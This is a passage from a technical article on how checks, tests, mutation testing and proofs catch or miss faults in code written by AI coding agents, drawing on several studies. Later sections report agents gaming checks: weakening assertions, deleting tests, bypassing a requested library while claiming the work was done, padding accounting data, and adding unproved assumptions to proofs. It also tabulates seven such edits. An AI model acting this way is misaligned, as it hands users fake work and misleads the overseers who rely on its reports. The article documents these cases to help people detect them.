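| Functions with a reproduced bug | 1,050 | 1,824 |
| Of these, missed by the other method | 312 | 1,086 |
| Tests that show a crash | 56% | 29% |
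| Tests that show a wrong output | 30% | 57% |
| Estimated model cost | at least $2,821 | $1,637 |

Reading the code found more bugs, cost less and was better at finding wrong outputs. One likely reason is that a contract catches any crash it doesn't allow, but catches a wrong output only if it is strong enough to rule that output out. The pipeline mainly contributed unusual inputs that a reader overlooks, such as a password longer than a library's limit.

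One of the researchers then judged 50 bugs from each method without knowing which method had found them, and accepted 72% of the pipeline's and 70% of the reader's. Across both methods, the researcher accepted 82% of the bugs that a test had triggered through the running application, but 4 of the 18 that appeared only when a test called the function directly. A reproduced violation can therefore still be behaviour the developers intended.

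Most mistakes in a contract also cause a visible failure. If a precondition is too loose or a postcondition too strict, CrossHair returns a counterexample, which the auditor can trace to the contract. If a precondition is too strict, it fails when CrossHair analyses a function that makes a call violating it. But a postcondition that is too weak, like the one that checks only the order of amounts, causes no failure.

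### Checkers that models derive from documents and tests

Besides the code itself, a model can use documentation and existing tests as evidence of what the code should do. LISA, described earlier, takes a C or C++ library and its documentation and produces a set of test programs. One model writes sequences of calls, and a stronger one adds assertions after each group of calls. A developer confirms every failure that LISA reports as a possible bug.

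LISA found 12 of the 25 historical bugs, while the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz found 2. One of the 12 was in the database engine SQLite, which evaluated `0 OR 2` as 2 instead of 1 (true). LISA's test contained `assert(val == 1)`, which checks for one exact value, so not all of LISA's success comes from looser conditions.

Documentation alone led to 4 detections. Invariants that Daikon inferred from runs of the library led to 5, and the two together led to 12. Yang and colleagues counted a detection only if the test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. This rule excludes false alarms, so the trial doesn't show how often a reported bug would be one.

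Souza, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *FlyCatcher*, start from tests instead. Their system turns a test, which runs on fixed inputs, into a runtime checker that can watch any execution of the program. One test for ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems, looks roughly like this in Python:

```
node.add_child("a")
node.remove_child("a")
assert len(node.get_children()) == 0
```

A faulty `get_children` that always returned an empty set would pass. The checker that FlyCatcher derived, also simplified, keeps its own record of what the children should be:

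```
def check(node, method, name, record):     # runs after each add or remove
    expected = record.setdefault(node, set())
    if method == "add_child":    expected.add(name)
    if method == "remove_child": expected.discard(name)
    assert node.get_children() == expected
```

It fails on the faulty version as soon as anyone adds a child.

The difficult part is working out what the constants in a test mean. In `numbers.append(1); assert len(numbers) == 1`, the last 1 is a count. A tool that took it for the appended value would produce a checker that requires a length of 5 after `numbers.append(5)`. FlyCatcher's language model uses names, comments and related tests to tell such cases apart. The model writes the checker without access to the code of the methods under test, so it can't copy their bugs.

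FlyCatcher runs each new checker alongside other tests and returns any failure to the model for another attempt. It produced 334 checkers from 400 tests of four large Java systems, and 300 of them raised no alarm when the researchers ran the systems' full test suites. This validation assumes that the current system is correct. If the validation tests trigger an existing bug, a correct checker fails and FlyCatcher has the model change it. The method is therefore better suited to catching bugs introduced later.

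Souza and colleagues measured fault detection with mutation testing, which plants small faults on purpose and counts how many the checks detect. The original ZooKeeper tests reached 3,366 faulty versions of the program and missed 1,822 of them. Adding the checkers caught 26 of those. The researchers inspected 30 of the rest and found that 18 didn't change the program's behaviour, while the other 12 could be detected only under conditions that the tests never created. T2C, an earlier tool without a language model, caught 5 of the 26. The researchers ran it only on those 26, so the comparison leaves out any faults that T2C alone would have caught.

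False alarms were rare per call. In ZooKeeper, the checkers raised 169 in about 5.5 million calls during runs with simulated network faults, and in the database Cassandra they raised none in 37,600. But each of the 80 ZooKeeper checkers had a five-minute run, so 169 alarms is about one every two and a half minutes of running time. More than half of the checkers in each system were never triggered.

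### Agents that work against a prover

All these tools test contracts on some executions, while a prover tries to show that a contract holds for every input. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how coding agents wrote encryption and network software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. SPARK's prover, GNATprove, turns every contract and every possible run-time error into a proof obligation, a statement that must hold for all permitted inputs.

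The agent writes tests, contracts and code, then runs GNATprove and reads which obligations remain unproved, often with a counterexample. It decides whether each failure comes from a bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant or a limit of the prover, makes a change and tries again. Philipp gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The review mattered because the agent once made a proof succeed by adding assumptions it hadn't proved.

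Four layers of automatic checks surround the agent:

| Layer | Compares the program with | Can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | the written contracts, for every input | overflow, reads outside an array, departures from a contract |
| Known-answer tests | outputs published with a standard | a misread standard, on the inputs tested |
| Interoperability tests | independent programs such as OpenSSH | misunderstandings that the agent's code and tests share |
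| Timing tests | the same program on different secrets | running times that reveal a secret |

GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations in the collection, but the software still had defects. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several security levels, the agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number. This is correct only for the lowest level, which passed its known-answer tests. The tests for the higher levels exposed the error.

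Another defect was in SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. Both sides calculate encryption keys from four byte strings:

```
digest(K + H + X + session_id)     # the standard
digest(K + X + H + session_id)     # the agent's code
```

The agent swapped two of the strings. The swap caused no run-time errors, and no contract specified the order, so no proof obligation covered the mistake. The handshake with OpenSSH seemed to succeed, but the first encrypted packet was wrong. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed the error because both copies would have shared it, just as a round-trip check misses errors that cancel out.

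The count of 49,280 includes both strong and weak guarantees. For hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange method, GNATprove proved that the code computes the right function. For FrodoKEM, SSH and most other parts, it proved little beyond the absence of run-time errors, a condition that a program returning only zeros could also meet.

Philipp estimates about six hours of supervision for FrodoKEM, against six weeks for a junior developer who wrote and proved a similar version by hand. He presents this single comparison as illustrative only.

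### Proving a program or checking each result

A proof about a program has to be updated when the program changes. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) avoided this for the parts that change most in Axon, a compiler that Claude Code wrote in Lean. For the basic translation, the agent proved that the machine code behaves as the source does for every valid source program.

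The compiler's optimisations rewrite a program to make it faster. Each time one runs, it outputs the new program with a certificate, a list of facts that should show that the old and new programs behave alike. A checker examines the certificate, and if the check fails, the compiler continues with the old program, much as Randell's recovery block falls back on an alternative. Claude Code didn't prove the optimisation code correct, but it did prove the checker correct, so an accepted rewrite is safe even if the code that produced it has bugs.

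One optimisation moves constant assignments out of loops so that they run only once. An early version assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout, which is false here:

```
for i in range(n):
    x = 1
    a[i] = x
    x = 2
    b[i] = x
```

The checker rejected the certificate for a loop of this kind. The faulty optimisation was still usable for loops that assign only one value to each variable, because the assumption is true for them. At first, the checker also raised false alarms because it couldn't handle some comparisons in correct certificates. In Axon, a false alarm reduces speed but doesn't make the output wrong.

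The checker took about 1,000 lines of code and its proof another 4,500, while all the optimisations together took roughly 1,350. With the proved checker in place, Claude Code could change the optimisations without new proofs. In one case, it took minutes to rewrite the rule for assigning variables to registers, the processor's fast storage slots, and the change made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast.

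The proofs covered rare cases that tests might never reach. One proof failed until the agent added a missing case for copying a decimal number from memory to a register. But a test found that Axon was using a register that macOS reserves. The proofs relied on a model of the processor, and it was not obvious how to include an operating system rule in that model.

Rinard's proofs for Axon include a totality theorem, under which the compiler always produces machine code for a valid source program. This theorem is needed because a compiler that rejected every source program would still satisfy a theorem that every program it outputs is correct. The optimisations are not guaranteed to succeed, since the checker may reject any of them.

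For an agent's own script, checking each result is usually the practical choice. The assertions on order and counts do this for `sort_amounts`, whatever sorting method it uses. They can reject a wrong list but can't produce the right one, so the agent still needs a fallback or a repair.

### Testing the specification itself

A specification is the set of preconditions and postconditions that a program must meet. The specification for IronFleet, a distributed system with a machine-checked proof, didn't require the system to process each request exactly once, so the proof still passed after researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests.

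In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) test for such gaps in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. They call a specification strong if it has at least one valid input and its postcondition allows exactly one output for each valid input. They call it weak if the postcondition allows two or more outputs for some valid input.

"Strong" here describes a single specification, whereas "stronger" has so far compared two checks. The two ideas are connected because a postcondition stronger than a strong specification would have to reject the only permitted output for some input.

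To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert looks for a second program that meets it and gives a different output. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given height, but its postcondition requires only `result >= 0`. DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted that too. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

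To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert uses Dafny to try to prove that two calls with the same input give the same output. Dafny can use only the contract, not the method's code, so the proof succeeds only if the contract allows at most one output for each input.

An agent can try the replacement on Python code too. If it changes the body of `sort_amounts` to `return []` and the assertion about order still passes, the postcondition is too weak. In a sample of 491 Dafny methods, a search with every available kind of change exposed 404 weak specifications, and replacing the body with default values alone exposed 73% of them.

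Silva and colleagues labelled the specifications of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, 587 as strong and 3,323 as weak. These counts don't show how often strong specifications occur naturally, because the makers of the larger benchmark had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. The errors in the existing labels are more informative. In the larger benchmark's files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were actually weak. People had labelled the 218 methods in the other benchmark, and 19 of their strong labels were also wrong.

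Contradictory preconditions are another danger. No input satisfies the precondition `x > 5 and x < 3`, so a prover accepts any program that has it. DafnyCert tests for this by trying to prove `false` from the conditions. As a run-time assertion, the same precondition would fail on the first call.

A weak specification can be right for its purpose, such as when the task is to "return any customer in the South" or when a result only has to fall within a tolerance. A strong specification can still be incorrect. One that Silva and colleagues examined allowed exactly one output, but not the one the task asked for.

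Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, test specifications against the intended behaviour with a method called COINS. It uses 164 small programming problems with known correct outputs, and makes wrong outputs by planting faults in correct programs. A specification passes if a model using the proof assistant Rocq can prove that the specification accepts every correct output, and can't prove that it accepts any wrong one.

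One of the problems is to sort every third element of a list and leave the others in place. In Python, the experts' specification is roughly:

```
assert Counter(out) == Counter(xs)
assert all(out[i] == xs[i] for i in range(len(xs)) if i % 3 != 0)
assert out[::3] == sorted(out[::3])
```

For `[5, 1, 2, 3]`, the correct output is `[3, 1, 2, 5]`. Without the first line, `[0, 1, 2, 0]` would pass too.

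The share of specifications that passed ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both models from 2025. These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications, because COINS also fails a correct specification if the model can't find the proofs. Even with specifications written by experts, the best prover among the six models completed the proofs for all correct outputs in only 50 of 164 cases.

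## Why a check can pass on a wrong result

A postcondition may be too weak to rule out a wrong output, and in a round-trip check the inverse operation may undo a mistake. A pass is therefore only evidence that a result is right, and the strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often wrong results also pass.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results and 800 of them are right. Its check passes 98% of the right results and 40% of the wrong ones, so 784 right results and 80 wrong ones pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that a result is right from 80% to about 91% (784 of 864).

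Now suppose the agent tends to misread its tasks and writes both the code and the check from the same misreading. The wrong results then often match what the check tests for, and 90% of them pass. Confidence after a pass is 784 out of 964, or about 81%, barely higher than before the check.

| Wrong results that pass | Right, passes | Right, fails | Wrong, passes | Wrong, fails | Passes that are right | Failures that are wrong |
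|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 784 | 16 | 80 | 120 | 91% | 88% |
| 90% | 784 | 16 | 180 | 20 | 81% | 56% |

The last column shows a second problem. A check that passes most wrong results rarely catches a real error, so nearly half of its failures are false alarms.

In general, let p be the share of results that are right, s the share of right results that pass, and w the share of wrong results that pass. Confidence after a pass is:

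`p*s / (p*s + (1 - p)*w)`

Removing every false alarm (s = 1) leaves the first figure at 91%, while halving w to 20% raises it to 95%. When w equals s, a pass gives no evidence about whether the result is correct. `assert True` is the extreme case, because every result passes.

Adding a check helps only if it catches errors that the existing checks miss. A second check with the same rates as the first but independent mistakes would raise confidence in the result from 91% to 96%. If the second check passes every result that the first one passes, confidence stays at 91%, however many such checks the agent adds.

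### When the code and the check share a mistake

An agent usually writes the check itself, soon after the code and from the same understanding of the task. It can also read the code while deciding what to assert. The assertion then easily records what the program does instead of what it should do. In this invented example, the shop delivers free of charge from 50 dollars upwards and otherwise charges 5:

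```
def delivery(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5      # should be >=
```

An agent that reads this function and tests the boundary may well write `assert delivery(50) == 5`. The assertion passes even though 50 is the only whole-dollar input that exposes the fault. When somebody later corrects the function, the assertion fails and the correction looks like a mistake.

Older test generators, such as EvoSuite for Java, make this mistake by design, because they run the program and turn its outputs into assertions. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, examined whether language models do better. They showed four models a Java method with a test and asked whether the assertion was correct. They paired the same correct assertions with both correct methods and methods containing a planted fault. With the surrounding class and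 documentation in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini recognised 60% of the assertions as correct beside correct code and 47% beside faulty code. For DeepSeek V3 the figures were 55% and 39%.

These models are now old, but another of the study's findings helps explain the effect. Replacing descriptive names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` and `path` with `test0` and `var0` lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. Descriptive names indicate some of what the programmer intended, and without them a model has to infer that mostly from the code.

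A newer experiment comes closer to what coding agents do. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to programming problems, and kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. Each model then wrote tests, either with its faulty code still in the conversation or in a fresh session with only the task description. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the code was in the conversation and 25% when it was not. All five models did better without the code.

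When models had both the description and the code, their tests' fault detection rate was on average only 1.9 points higher than with the code alone, so the models seem to have relied on the code once they had it. Prompts that made them reason first, summarise the code or question their own tests didn't close the gap with tests written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when prompted to question them, but they detected fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone.

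The difference probably comes from the assertions rather than the inputs. The tests written from the description often reached the faulty behaviour less often than the others, but they detected it more often. In the delivery example, both `delivery(50) == 5` and `delivery(50) == 0` reach the fault, but only the second detects it.

If 86% of wrong results pass, and the other two rates stay as in the calculation above, a pass raises confidence from 80% to 82%. If 75% pass, it raises confidence to 84%. These estimates are pessimistic because Konstantinou and colleagues had discarded faults that were easy to detect. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also concentrates on difficult faults in model-written code. Generated test suites detected at most about 30% of them, even with explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger the faults.

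### Assertions that protect a fault

A wrong assertion can outlast the session in which an agent wrote it. For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past pull requests to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty version without seeing the correct one. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed and covered the changed lines.

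The researchers ran each test on both versions, which gives four possible outcomes. Applied to the delivery function, they look like this:

| Assertion | Faulty code | Correct code | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delivery(50) == 0` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| `delivery(50) == 5` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `delivery(80) == 0` | passes | passes | weak |
| `delivery(20) == 4` | fails | fails | invalid |

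"Weak" here means only that the test can't tell these two versions apart. It may still catch other faults. The shares in the three projects were:

| Label | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Many test generators keep only tests that pass on the current code. That rule would discard every fault-revealing test in the table and keep every fault-enforcing one.

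One planted fault in SciPy inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that this error should occur, so it passed on the faulty code. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3–9% of the fault-revealing ones. An assertion that an ordinary call should fail is therefore worth rechecking.

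Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through each project's later pull requests. By the end, 83–91% still passed on the fault and failed on correct code. Most of the others dropped out because somebody had rewritten the faulty lines. The developers' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% for Qiskit and 8% for pandas.

These shares depend on the study's design. The faults were artificial, the project's tests had already missed all of them, and the model's goal rewarded agreement with the code. Agents working from a clear bug report should do better.

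### What people's checks caught

Programmers had trouble writing good checks long before language models were writing them. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) had 24 programmers write checks for an aerospace program. Each programmer first wrote checks from the requirements alone, then added checks to an existing program written to those requirements.

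The checks found faults that a vote among 28 separately written versions had missed on a million random inputs, probably because an assertion can test intermediate values while a vote compares only final results. But the programmers differed greatly in how well they chose checks. Some sensible checks missed errors because they were in the wrong place, and many others raised false alarms.

Checks based on the requirements alone did worse than the same checks combined with ones based on the code. This seems to contradict the finding that models write better tests without seeing the code. The order of work may explain the difference, because the programmers wrote down what the requirements implied before they saw the program, which someone else had written. An agent could also write assertions from the task first and add others after reading the code, but Konstantinou and colleagues didn't test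 that combination.

### A flush from the wrong place

A check can also pass on wrong code even when nobody has copied a mistake. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a Python web framework, that was checked with the project's own test.

Programs often hold output in a buffer, and `flush()` sends it on immediately. Django wraps its output stream in an object whose `flush()` didn't reach the underlying stream. The repair should have made it do so. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, changed `write` instead. Simplified, the two versions are:

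```
# what the model added          # what the issue needed
def write(self, text):          def flush(self):
    self._out.write(text)           self._out.flush()
    self._out.flush()
```

The test replaces the underlying `flush` with a mock, a stand-in that records every call to it:

```
stdout.write("Working...")
stdout.flush()
stdout.write("OK")
assert underlying_flush.called
```

With the model's patch, the two writes each trigger a flush, and the explicit `stdout.flush()` still does nothing. The assertion passes because it asks whether a flush happened at any time. Clearing the record between the steps exposes the problem:

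```
stdout.write("Working...")
underlying_flush.reset_mock()       # clear the earlier calls
stdout.flush()
assert underlying_flush.called      # fails on the model's patch
```

The assertion also has to come before the next write, which would trigger another flush.

| Version | Project's test | After clearing the record | Stream that can't flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | fails | works |
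| Official repair | passes | passes | works |
| Qwen's patch | passes | fails | raises an exception |
| Devstral's patch | passes | passes | works |

The last column shows a new bug. Some output objects support `write` but not `flush`, and Django accepted them before the patch.

Even the correct repairs caused an unintended flush. When Gao removed the explicit flush and bypassed the wrapper's writes, the assertion still passed on these repairs because Python flushes such an object when destroying it. Keeping a reference to the object until after the assertion prevented this, and the assertion then failed as it should. The case covers a single issue, and Qwen produced the same patch under two different prompts, so it shows how a check can pass wrongly but not how often this happens.

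### Mocks that run but don't test much

Mocks are common in agents' tests because they let a test run without a real bank, database or network. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how well models and agents write them. Its benchmark, MockBench, has 165 tasks, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. In each task, the model has to restore three things removed from a test suite: the mock objects, their programmed responses (called stubs), and the assertions about how the program used the mocks.

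The need for that last type of assertion is clear from one of their examples, a payment service that may try a charge three times but should retry only after a timeout. In Python, it looks roughly like this:

```
bank.authorize.side_effect = [TimeoutError, True, True]
assert charge("card-001", 150) is True
assert bank.authorize.call_count == 2
```

A correct service times out on the first attempt, succeeds on the second and stops. A faulty one makes a third attempt even though the second succeeded. Both return `True`, so the assertion about the result passes either way, and the unnecessary authorization shows up only in the call count.

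Ning and colleagues compared six language models with three coding agents: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code. The agents were much better at producing Java tests that compile and pass, but no better at reproducing the behaviour of the reference mocks or detecting faults in how the program used them. More time helped the agents a little with running the tests but didn't improve the mocks. Models could fairly easily decide which objects to replace, but had more trouble deciding what a stub should return and which arguments an assertion should require.

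Execution feedback probably explains the pattern. An agent gets an error message when a test doesn't compile and can repair the test, but nothing in the output shows when a passing test would also pass on faulty code.

An agent can also make the same mistake in a stub and in the code it tests. Suppose a bank's software raises an exception for a declined card, but the agent believes that it returns `False`. The agent writes code that handles `False` and a stub that returns `False`. Every assertion passes, but the program crashes the first time a real card is declined.

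### Planting faults to test the checks

Mutation testing, which Souza and colleagues used to evaluate FlyCatcher, supplies the missing feedback. A mutant is a version of the program with a planted change, such as `>` in place of `>=`. A test kills a mutant if it fails on it, and a mutant that passes every test survives. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

Take the corrected delivery function, `return 0 if total >= 50 else 5`, with totals in whole dollars. The first two assertions test totals of 80 and 20. The agent then adds one for 50 and another for 49:

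| Mutant | 80 and 20 | plus 50 | plus 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total < 50` | killed | killed | killed |
| `else 6` | killed | killed | killed |
| `total > 50` | survives | killed | killed |
| `total >= 60` | survives | killed | killed |
| `total >= 40` | survives | survives | killed |
| `total > 49` | survives | survives | survives |
| Mutation score | 2/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |

No test can kill the last mutant, because it behaves the same as the original for whole dollars. Such mutants are called equivalent, and no tool can identify all of them, so a score below 100% may be the best possible.

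The first two assertions run the function's only line, so their line coverage is complete, but they miss three real faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage correlates moderately with bug detection when a model writes tests from correct code. When the code has a bug, the model's tests can assert the buggy behaviour, so running more of the code may not help.

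Mutation testing also can't detect a misreading shared by the program and its checks. If free delivery should start at 60 dollars, the same four assertions still kill five mutants, including the correct one, `total >= 60`. The method measures whether the checks respond to changes in the program, with the present program taken as correct.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The system first generates tests for relevant lines that the original tests don't run. It then has a model write plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and generates new tests to reject them.

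The original tests accepted 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. So even on a benchmark with tests from real projects, roughly one pass in five was probably false. Comparisons of agents that write many tests with agents that write few use solve rates based on the same original tests.

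In one Django issue, a database password has to become text before the program passes it on:

```
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd          # accepted by the original test
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)     # correct
```

The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong patches passed. Testing a password stored as the number 1234 would expose them. Yu and colleagues sampled 100 of the rejected patches and classed 46 as wrong logic, 29 as incomplete repairs, 13 as type confusions and 12 as boundary errors.

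Tests for lines that had not run raised the number of issues with strengthened tests from 190 to 198 out of 500, and the wrong patches raised it to 251. The system also strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 issues from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Some rejections may be false alarms, because a model wrote the new tests and could have required details that only the reference patch has. The system includes a step to remove such requirements, but it may miss some.

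### Passing tests without the requested library

All these tests examined what the user wanted, but Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, found agents passing tests with something else. They gave GitHub's Copilot CLI a working data table written in React, a web framework, and asked it to rebuild the table as a reusable library in Angular, another framework. They compared the two versions with 222 browser tests. A library has no visible behaviour of its own, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use it.

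In 6 of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the tests | 165–189 | 148–173 |
| Score with the tests | 222 in all six runs | 221–222 in five runs, 161 in one |
| Runs where the demo bypassed the library, without the tests | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
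| Runs where the demo bypassed the library, with the tests | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, and their own unit tests didn't cover most of the interactive behaviour. With the tests, the scores were almost perfect, but in seven runs the demo page contained its own code for sorting, selecting or resizing, and the library's version was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, but its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing as done. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 never used the tests, and its library was real.

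The researchers used a crude form of mutation to confirm that a library was unused. They replaced its resizing code with a function that does nothing and reran the 29 resizing tests. All 29 still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, but 12 failed in a Claude run whose demo used the library. An agent can replace code this way in its own work, as with the body of `sort_amounts`.

All 222 tests were correct and the demo passed them, but the user had asked for a library and no test depended on one. In half of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude kept to the library in all three of its runs with that wording, while GPT-5.5 bypassed it in two of its three. With only three runs each, the difference between the models is uncertain.

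### Eight weeks of incidents in a running system

Checks also have to catch faults that nobody is looking for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant built on language models that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. The assistant has 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed and the automatic checks raised no alarm.

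Some of these were shared mistakes like those described above. One function looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong for the live system. Its tests passed because they put the file where the function expected it, and the live system silently ran without it for five days. In another case, 12 tests used a heading format that the real program never produces.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how much the 827 checks had helped. The checks could have prevented none of them and gave a partial warning in two. In 12 cases, no check for the failure existed because nobody had thought of that type of failure. The checks added after each incident would prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

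Wu's list leaves out any failure that the checks stopped in time, which partly explains the figure of zero and means the list can't show how many failures the checks prevented. Wu also judged the 87% himself, with help from Claude, which had co-written the system. The more reliable finding is that a check written after a failure tends to cover that failure and little else.

Some checks had never worked at all. A program that ran the checks read their code from the wrong field of a configuration file, so 67 of them executed an empty string:

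`exec("")`

In Python this does nothing and raises no exception, so all 67 checks passed for months. Wu discovered them through a rule that every new check must first be made to fail. Someone breaks the system in the way the check should detect, confirms that the check fails, and then repairs the system. One new check did not fail, which led Wu to the other 67.

People reading the assistant's messages noticed about 70% of the silent failures, often by asking something as simple as why a digest seemed shallow. Wu later added a daily job in which a language model criticises the previous day's output. The job found real faults, including an invented claim, but it also had a wrong file path itself and reported that a complete message had been cut off.

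## How agents weaken checks to fit wrong outputs

In most of the cases so far, the check stayed as somebody had written it and a wrong result got past it. An agent that writes both the program and its checks can also change a check that has failed. Take the advertising pipeline in which account A001 counts twice. The company total should be 25,000 but comes out at 35,000, and the agent compares it with the original spending:

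```
spend = stats["spend"].sum()     # 25,000
assert total == spend            # fails, total is 35,000
```

To correct the total, the agent would have to trace the extra 10,000 back through the join to a duplicate row in the staging table. It can get the check to pass much faster by editing one line of the check itself.

### Seven edits that hide a failure

| Form | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
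| Wider tolerance | `assert total == spend` | `assert abs(total - spend) <= 0.5 * spend` |
| Exact value replaced by "not empty" | `assert total == 25_000` | `assert total` |
| Expected value copied from the output | `assert total == 25_000` | `assert total == 35_000` |
| Failure caught and ignored | `assert total == spend` | `with suppress(AssertionError): assert total == spend` |
| Test skipped or deleted | `assert total == spend` | `pytest.skip("flaky")` |
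| Data altered until the figures agree | `spend = stats["spend"].sum()` | `spend = stats["spend"].sum() + 10_000` |
| Assumption added to a proof | `assert total == spend;` | `assume total == spend;` |

The wrong total exceeds the right one by 40%, so a tolerance of 50% accepts it. It would also accept any other total from 12,500 to 37,500, including the 15,000 that would remain if A001's spending were left out. `assert total` is even looser, because Python treats every number except zero as true, and NaN as well.

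Copying 35,000 into the assertion is worse than weakening it. The new check rejects the 25,000 that the old one accepted, so when somebody later repairs the join, the assertion fails and the repair looks like a mistake.

Pytest, a common testing tool for Python, lists skipped tests in its results, but deleted tests don't appear there. Altering the data leaves the assertion unchanged, so a reviewer who reads only the changes to the tests won't notice anything. The last row is in Dafny, where the prover has to prove an `assert` statement but accepts an `assume` statement without proof.

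### Instances in test repair and bookkeeping

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) documents two of these edits in a system of language-model agents that tests the user interface of a large business application. One agent picks a feature, others plan and write a browser test for it, and a repair agent rewrites any test that fails and sends it back to run again. Lee analysed 300 consecutive execution reports produced over 126 days.

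In one group of tests, the agent made this change at the fourth repair:

```
- expect(value).toBe(5)
+ expect(value).toBeTruthy()
```

The new line is the JavaScript counterpart of `assert total`, so it passes when the value is 7. In another group, a navigation test kept failing until the agent deleted it on the seventh retry. The final report marked the run as completed with a 100% pass rate.

Lee counts a group of tests as repaired if all its tests pass within the retry limit, and 7 of the 10 groups met that condition. Weakening an assertion or deleting a test can also make a group pass, so the seven may include groups whose tests no longer check what they should. The two edits are documented, but Lee doesn't say how many of the repairs weakened a test, and all the reports come from one system.

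Penrose, a company that builds accounting software, saw agents alter the data instead. In its AccountingBench, models that could not match the bank balance used unrelated transactions to close the gap. Suppose the books show 40 dollars more cash than the bank because nobody recorded a rent payment. The agent finds an unrelated 40-dollar purchase, already recorded as paid by credit card, and records it again as a cash payment. The balances now agree, so the check passes, but the rent is still missing and the purchase appears twice.

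### Proofs with the hard part assumed

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports the same problem in proofs. Its researchers trained a small language model to write proofs for Verus, a prover for programs in the language Rust. The model has to add hints until Verus accepts that a program meets its contract. One program should return true if every number in a list `l` is below a threshold `t`:

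```
for i in 0..l.len() {
    if l[i] >= t { return false; }
}
assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
true
```

The model added the `assume` line, which assumes what the proof had to establish, that every element is below `t`. The loop happens to be correct, and a real proof would show that after each step all the elements checked so far are below `t`. With the assumption, Verus would also accept the function without its loop, even though it would then return true for every list.

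The most common trick was to change the contract. In one example, the model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which marks the start of the postconditions. This turned them into conditions the caller has to meet, so Verus had nothing left to prove. Another proof had an endless loop before the final line. Code after such a loop never runs, so any claim about it is true. Newer versions of Verus prevent this by requiring a proof that each loop ends.

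An assumption does less harm when the reader knows about it. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) had Claude prove that a linked list, in which each item points to its neighbours, behaves as specified. They counted the `assume` statements as the work went on, and the number fell from 75 to 11. Verus reported 45 verified items and no errors, but it would have reported no errors even if nobody had counted the assumptions. The 11 that remain all concern one step, which the researchers identify as unproved.

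### Tests that no correct program can pass

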